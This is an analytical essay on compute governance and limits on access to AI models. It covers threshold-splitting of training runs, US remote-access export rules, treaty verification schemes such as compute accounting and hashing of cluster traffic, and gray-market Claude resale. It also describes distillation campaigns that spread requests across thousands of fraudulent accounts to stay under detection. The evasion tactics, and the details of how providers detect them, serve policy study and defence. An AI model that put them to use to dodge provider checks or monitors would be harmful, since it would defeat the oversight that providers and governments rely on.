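Almost every proposal for monitoring compute has a threshold, because checking every customer would be expensive and intrusive. Banks have long experience of customers evading thresholds. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers with $45,000 to deposit bring in $9,000 at a time, perhaps to five different banks, leaving each bank with an unremarkable deposit. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, even if the money was legal.

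Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, described "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a large training run among several providers so that none of them sees enough to report. They expected this to be hard to detect unless providers share information, and judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was not keeping up with the risk. They were unsure how likely anyone was to try it.

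Sharing information is awkward because cloud companies compete with one another. In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested that the US government explain what providers could share without breaking antitrust law. A shared record would catch a customer who splits orders among providers under one name. It would be less effective against someone who recruits others to rent on their behalf, as methamphetamine makers did to buy cold medicine. Recruiting companies that can each plausibly rent hundreds of AI chips should be harder than recruiting people to buy a box of tablets, if the checks identify the companies' real owners.

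A lower monitoring threshold makes it more expensive to split training across sites, but it also brings more universities and small firms under monitoring. Lowering the threshold may not be enough by itself. Rahman (2026) modeled the problem in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that developers could spread training over sites that each fall below every proposed threshold. Rahman argued, however, that chip registries combined with whistleblower programs, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work could make such projects detectable again.

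### US rules in December 2026

The United States first tried to regulate uses of computing power directly in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden sought to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. The order was revoked in January 2025.

The export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 reintroduces customer checks through overseas data centers. Its compute threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used above, 750 chips would take just over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the rule lets Chinese companies do a good deal of ordinary computing but not train the largest models quickly.

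The rule also makes some attempt to prevent splitting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator must add up the compute it provides across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole. This definition depends on how the sites are connected, not on who the customer is, so it doesn't obviously cover a customer who rents from unrelated companies. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The agency is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and the firm expects the rule's method of adding up compute to be one of the main issues.

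The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" will be difficult to police. Chinese companies may still rent large amounts of compute for these systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. A data center that relies on the exemption has to know that its customer is running a recommender and not training a general-purpose model on the same chips. This requires the data center to classify the customer's workload, and the customer would have a strong reason to mislead it.

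It is too early to say how well the rule works. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the agency had previously urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The House passed that bill, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Congress may now grant that authority through the annual defense bill. Eastland reports that one measure attached to the defense bill, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers.

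Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)). Voluntary reports would help with customers a provider already wants to drop, but probably not with its most valuable ones.

NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia told buyers it would stop selling to any company that rents more than half of its chips to Chinese firms. For a large operator, this limit is much looser than the government's. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, although that is more than six times the amount at which the government's rule applies.

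The US government can punish a foreign data center most easily by cutting off its supply. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what US suppliers can sell them (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Losing access to new chips is a serious penalty for a company that wants to grow, but it does much less to stop one that already has the chips it needs.

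### Checking on governments

Customer checks work only if the provider's government wants them to. A treaty that limited AI development would have to deal with governments that could order their own cloud companies to lie. No such treaty exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might verify compliance with one.

The basic method is a form of bookkeeping called "compute accounting". A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available each month. Its operator declares what it used them for, inspectors verify a sample of the declarations, and everyone can see how many hours remain unexplained. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were among those who proposed this method, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They also suggested that inspectors could start by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras,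 because physical access can substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Inspectors need records that account for nearly all of an operator's chip-hours. Suppose the records account for 96%. The missing 4% is about 300,000 chip-hours a month, far too little for a forbidden run of 7.2 million, but the same gap every month would add up to that in two years. Inspectors would have to track the total over time, and an operator could always blame the gap on idle or broken chips.

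With a chip registry, inspectors would know how many chips to look for. Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Some governments may build partial versions for other reasons. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A registry can't list chips smuggled before it began, and inspectors would need something like location verification to confirm that a registered chip is still where its owner says it is.

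Engineers could also build meters into the chips to count the operations they perform. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. Chip production may also be less concentrated in eight years, so today's chokepoint may be gone by the time the meters are ready.

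Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to detect a violation. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until there is much more research, whereas whistleblower programs need no new technology.

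How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person involved in a forbidden project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99%.

With 20 people it is about 10%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, as well as money. He notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

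Automation will probably reduce what monitors can learn from insiders. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement comes into force. A secret project would then need fewer people who might talk. He adds that monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers.

Inspectors would also need the right to go wherever a tip leads them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No state has ever used this power, so it is hard to say whether a government with something to hide would comply. For known developers, Scher suggests permanent auditors, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

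All of these methods work much better on large projects than on small ones. Scher cites research which found that developers worked out about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A ban on very large training runs may therefore be enforceable even if a ban on research that makes training more efficient is not. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and testing them properly takes enough compute to be noticed.

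### Inspections that reveal too much

A government that is complying with a restriction may still refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure its rivals that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For example, a visit that lets a rival count the missiles at a base may also help the rival target them.

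Write a for the least access that would satisfy the other side, and b for the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

a ≤ b.

If an inspection must reveal more to detect cheating than the inspected country can safely reveal, no inspection is acceptable, even if both sides would be better off with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq complained in the 1990s that UN weapons inspectors were spies, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

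The risk of inspections exposing secrets is greater for AI in one respect, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model, while someone who sees a missile still has to build one. Inspectors with enough access to a developer's code, data and weights to verify what it had trained could take everything valuable about the model. Companies would object to such access as strongly as governments.

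Researchers have replied that inspectors can check data without seeing it, which would raise b without raising a. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most concrete designs. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Anyone who has a file can recalculate its hash, and changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

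The design has four steps:

1. Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world calculate a hash of all the traffic that passes.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that neither side can secretly copy from.
4. The facility checks the data against the hashes and the rules, and tells the inspector only whether the operator complied.

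If the operator altered the record afterward, the inspector would catch the change because the data would no longer match its hash. The inspector needs relatively few checks. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999<sup>3200</sup>). The design also lets the operator watch everything the devices send to the inspector, to check that they send no secrets along with the hashes.

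Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months. They leave the secure facility to others. AI systems often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so an honest record may not match exactly. The design assumes that guards or cameras prevent anyone from adding a cable or carrying out a disk. The device would make it difficult to get the results of a secret training run out of a monitored data center, but it would not find an undeclared data center.

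Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power, particularly if the equipment that detects violations can also shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Hashes keep a data center's computations secret, but not its location or size, and a rival could use a full list of sites to choose targets. A government reveals little by declaring its biggest commercial sites, because satellites and power use already reveal them. Declaring small or military sites would reveal much more, and inspectors would also struggle most to find those sites on their own.

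## How well have limits on access to AI models held?

A company that sells access to an AI model has an advantage over a data center inspector because all requests arrive at computers the company controls, where it can read and refuse them. But it often can't tell who sent a request or from which country, and most limits on access depend on knowing that.

### Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It said OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the chatbot. The block ended on April 28, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

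Because Italy blocked ChatGPT suddenly, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) could compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries who still had access. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the block, Italians who belonged to a company or other organization became about 50% less likely to publish a new release of their software. The drop then disappeared, and the researchers suspected that it had happened because people spent time looking for ways around the block.

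Later analysis did not support the 50% figure. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which analyzed more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down. However, *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

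Output is an indirect measure of whether a block holds. Output might not fall if people evaded the block, if GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard were still available, or if ChatGPT in 2023 was not much help. Evasion also makes the measured effect smaller than the effect on people who lost access. If a third of users kept their access, an average loss of 8.7% would mean a loss of about 13% among the rest.

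There is some direct evidence of evasion. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the expected level. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9%. But some people who searched for a VPN may never have used one, and many employers prohibit VPNs on work computers.

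The authority didn't need to keep every Italian out to get what it wanted. Its real target was OpenAI, which responded within four weeks.

### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. At first, opening an account required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether this kept scientists out. The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The polished versions used some words, such as "delve", far more often. The researchers then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

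By August 2023, the classifier flagged 22.29% of preprints from China and 11.07% of those from countries with legal access. The gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot opened to the general public at the end of that month. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, the rates for restricted and unrestricted countries had not differed significantly.

The classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, but the rates were similar in both groups of countries, so these errors can't explain an 11-point gap. A bigger limitation is that it detects only the use of ChatGPT to write or edit abstracts. If American scientists used ChatGPT mostly for coding and Chinese scientists mostly for polishing English, Chinese scientists would look like heavier users even if they weren't. The classifier also counts papers rather than people, and one person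 with an account can polish a whole laboratory's abstracts.

Scientists who don't write in English every day also have more to gain from ChatGPT, so the restriction may have cut Chinese use from an even higher level. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about 2 percentage points higher in those with restricted access. This makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule one out, since China may differ from South Korea in other ways. If the restriction had halved use in China, the unrestricted rate would have been about 45%, four times the rate in countries with legal access, which seems implausible for the summer of 2023.

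The result may not apply to the general public, because scientists are probably better than most people at finding workarounds and have strong reasons to publish in English.

### Tighter checks and a gray market

AI companies have since tightened their controls. In July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to block requests from unsupported countries. Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models in China, blocks connections from there and requires a foreign phone number and a payment card with a matching billing address. In September 2025, it also banned companies majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions, which could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

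In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Most earlier checks were much less intrusive. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Businesses may have to give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside contractor holds the images, and Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train models.

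A gray market still sells access to Claude in China for as little as 10% of the official price. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain with three levels. Suppliers provide accounts. Resellers pass customers' requests to Anthropic through servers abroad and return the answers. The customers are programmers, students, professors, companies and smaller resellers. Few participants do more than one or two of these jobs, so if one reseller is closed, its suppliers and customers can find another.

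The Chinese government could disrupt the resale trade more easily than Anthropic can, because the resellers advertise and take payment inside China, where unregistered AI services are illegal. But officials seldom punish the small ones, and Qian judges that Beijing is not especially motivated to keep Chinese programmers away from American models. To enforce its rule, Anthropic depends on a government with little interest in doing so, much as tax authorities once depended on tax havens.

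The ID check also applies only to some users. Qian mentions still being able to use Claude in mainland China without being asked for ID. Australian platforms likewise left many children's accounts in place because they never asked the account holders to prove their age.

### Why restricted access costs less than legal access

Chinese buyers pay 70–90% less than the official price for access to Claude, whereas the textbook account of black markets predicts that enforcement makes a forbidden good more expensive. Qian gives several explanations, some with more evidence than others.

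Resellers can undercut the official price because they obtain access for less. Anthropic charges programmers for each request they send through its API, but it also sells monthly subscriptions at a flat rate. Suppose a $200 subscription allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API. A reseller who divides it among ten customers can charge each of them $20 for use that would cost $200 through the API and break even. Resellers also use free trial credit, discounts meant for schools or companies, and other customers' unused allowances.

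Fraud can make access even cheaper, because an account opened with a stolen credit card costs the reseller almost nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud.

Some resellers may also substitute a cheap model for the expensive one a customer paid for, and the customer can't see which model answered. Resellers can inflate the amount of text they bill for, which raises the total bill even when the price per unit looks low.

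Finally, resellers may sell their customers' logs, the records of what customers asked and how the model replied. Logs of real programming work would be valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers say that resellers make their profit from the logs and offer cheap access only to attract customers. But nobody has verified whether resellers systematically sell logs, or to whom. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate online, but they may not have come from resellers.

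The textbook account assumes that evasion makes a good more expensive to supply. Cigarette smugglers in New York avoid that extra cost by buying where taxes are low. Resellers of AI access buy where the provider charges less, or make the provider or the owner of a stolen card pay. Anthropic could therefore shrink part of this market by changing its prices or its subscription limits, without identifying any resellers. Raising the resellers' costs would take much longer to work. If tighter checks made gray-market access five times as expensive, a buyer who had been paying 10% of the official price would still pay only half the official price.

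### What resellers' customers receive

Tests have confirmed that some resellers misrepresent what they sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resold access to American and other models without the providers' permission. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers, and most of these researchers worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the end of the study.

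The team tested three of the most popular resellers in detail, sending the same questions to eight models through each reseller and through the official API. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

Despite that result, the three services were probably supplying the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues also tested them with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its responses to a set of chosen questions, and all three appeared to match. The researchers suspect that resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

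Fingerprinting gave better evidence of swaps elsewhere. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 did not match the model being sold. Two services sold "GPT-5" that behaved like a small open-weight Chinese model, and one of them charged the full official price. When the team tested the method on systems whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones, so it would be expected to flag about one of the 24 if all were honest. Price did not predict how closely a service matched the official one.

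Because of the low quality, sales overstate how much restricted access the gray market provides. A customer in China who pays for GPT-5 and gets a Chinese model has not evaded the restrictions. The findings cover only three services in late 2025, though, and provide little evidence about Claude, which the team did not test.

### What resale does to a provider's data

Resale also distorts the provider's data about its customers. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and server, not the person who typed the request. If 100 customers in Shanghai share ten accounts that appear to be in Singapore, Anthropic's records show ten busy users in Singapore and none in China. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Qian hints that resale explains some of this, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies, so the ranking alone is weak evidence of resale.

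Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and it once exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Reselling access makes these patterns harder to detect, because a reseller may send many unrelated people's requests through one account and spread each person's requests over many accounts. Banning an account hurts the reseller, who can replace it within hours, but barely affects the customers.

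The provider still runs the model and reads each request, so it can refuse to help with something dangerous whoever is asking. But it can no longer connect a request to a person, which it would need to do to keep that person out or report them to the police.

### The dispute over distillation

The same resellers also serve customers who want to train their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

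On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies and three other Chinese companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation attacks on AI models. The agencies said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

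Anthropic published new figures that month. The table combines the company's February figures with the new ones, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
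| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

If the figures are right, exposing Moonshot and DeepSeek in February did not stop them. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects.

In June, Anthropic said that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in just over six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so looking at accounts one at a time would miss most of this activity. Spreading the exchanges across accounts is like splitting a bank deposit or a large training run to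 stay under a threshold.

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts that all test the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. To link a campaign to a company, Anthropic compares internet addresses and other technical details, and sometimes asks other AI companies what they have seen. It says that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Resellers make detection harder. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

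China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

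Both sides call distillation legitimate, but the US agencies object to the fake accounts and the evasion of providers' controls. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models was widespread and often openly described. This confirms the practice independently of the American companies, but it doesn't confirm the use of fraudulent accounts. The evidence for that accusation is mostly records that the public can't check, from companies that compete with the accused.

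No one knows how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. We can't work out how much it helped by counting exchanges, because some answers are much more useful for training than others.

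### Giving distillers less to collect

Providers can also make each account less useful to a distiller without knowing who owns it. The US agencies advised developers to alter their responses to suspected distillation attempts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90–99% and blocked harmless requests less than 0.1% of the time.

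This is more promising than another identity check, but Anthropic measured the result itself, before distillers had much time to adapt. Removing 99% of 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, which could be a substantial amount of data. An error rate of only 0.1% across 100 million requests from honest customers would affect 100,000 requests.

### Open weights

Account checks work only on models that people use through an account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model never has to prove their age, nationality or employer, and nobody can ban them. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Customer checks by cloud companies may still cover people who rent chips to run the largest open models, but smaller models run on a good home computer.

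Open weights limit how much an access rule can achieve even if nobody evades it. If a closed model is six months ahead of the best open one, perfect enforcement would keep restricted users about six months behind everyone else. If distillation helps an open model catch up in four months, that delay shrinks by a third, even for restricted users who never opened a fake account. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, and Anthropic warns that publishing a distilled model spreads its capabilities beyond any government's control.

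Open models may also reduce evasion by giving restricted users a legal alternative. When courts blocked many pirate sites at once, British internet users turned to legal subscriptions. Similarly, a Chinese programmer with a good local model has less reason to buy access from a reseller. The gray market will probably last as long as the best American models are noticeably better than the open ones.

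### Stopping most users and stopping a determined few

Limits on access can reduce a foreign industry's use of AI models even if some people get around them. Research on digital piracy cited by Bao and colleagues suggests that restrictions can deter casual users but not professionals. Something similar may be happening in China, where gray-market access is cheap but unreliable, and companies have good reason not to send trade secrets through an anonymous reseller. But nobody has measured how many Chinese people would use Claude if it were legal, so there is no good estimate of how many the limits keep out.

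A limit on access can stop most people and still fail to stop the most dangerous ones. Suppose that a million people in a restricted country want to use a model, 100 of them want its help with a serious crime, and access checks stop 95% of each group. About 50,000 people would still get through, including five of those 100. The number would probably be higher than five, because people planning a serious crime have more reason to keep trying. For this group, the model's refusal to help matters more than a check on who is asking.

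Distillers are also determined, but large campaigns expose them because they need so many answers. At Alibaba's alleged rate of about 1,150 exchanges per account, collecting 10 million answers would take almost 9,000 accounts, and their similar questions would form a pattern. Smaller projects need too few accounts to form such a pattern. In one of the papers Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. At the same rate, five accounts would supply 5,000 answers, and each would look like an ordinary customer.
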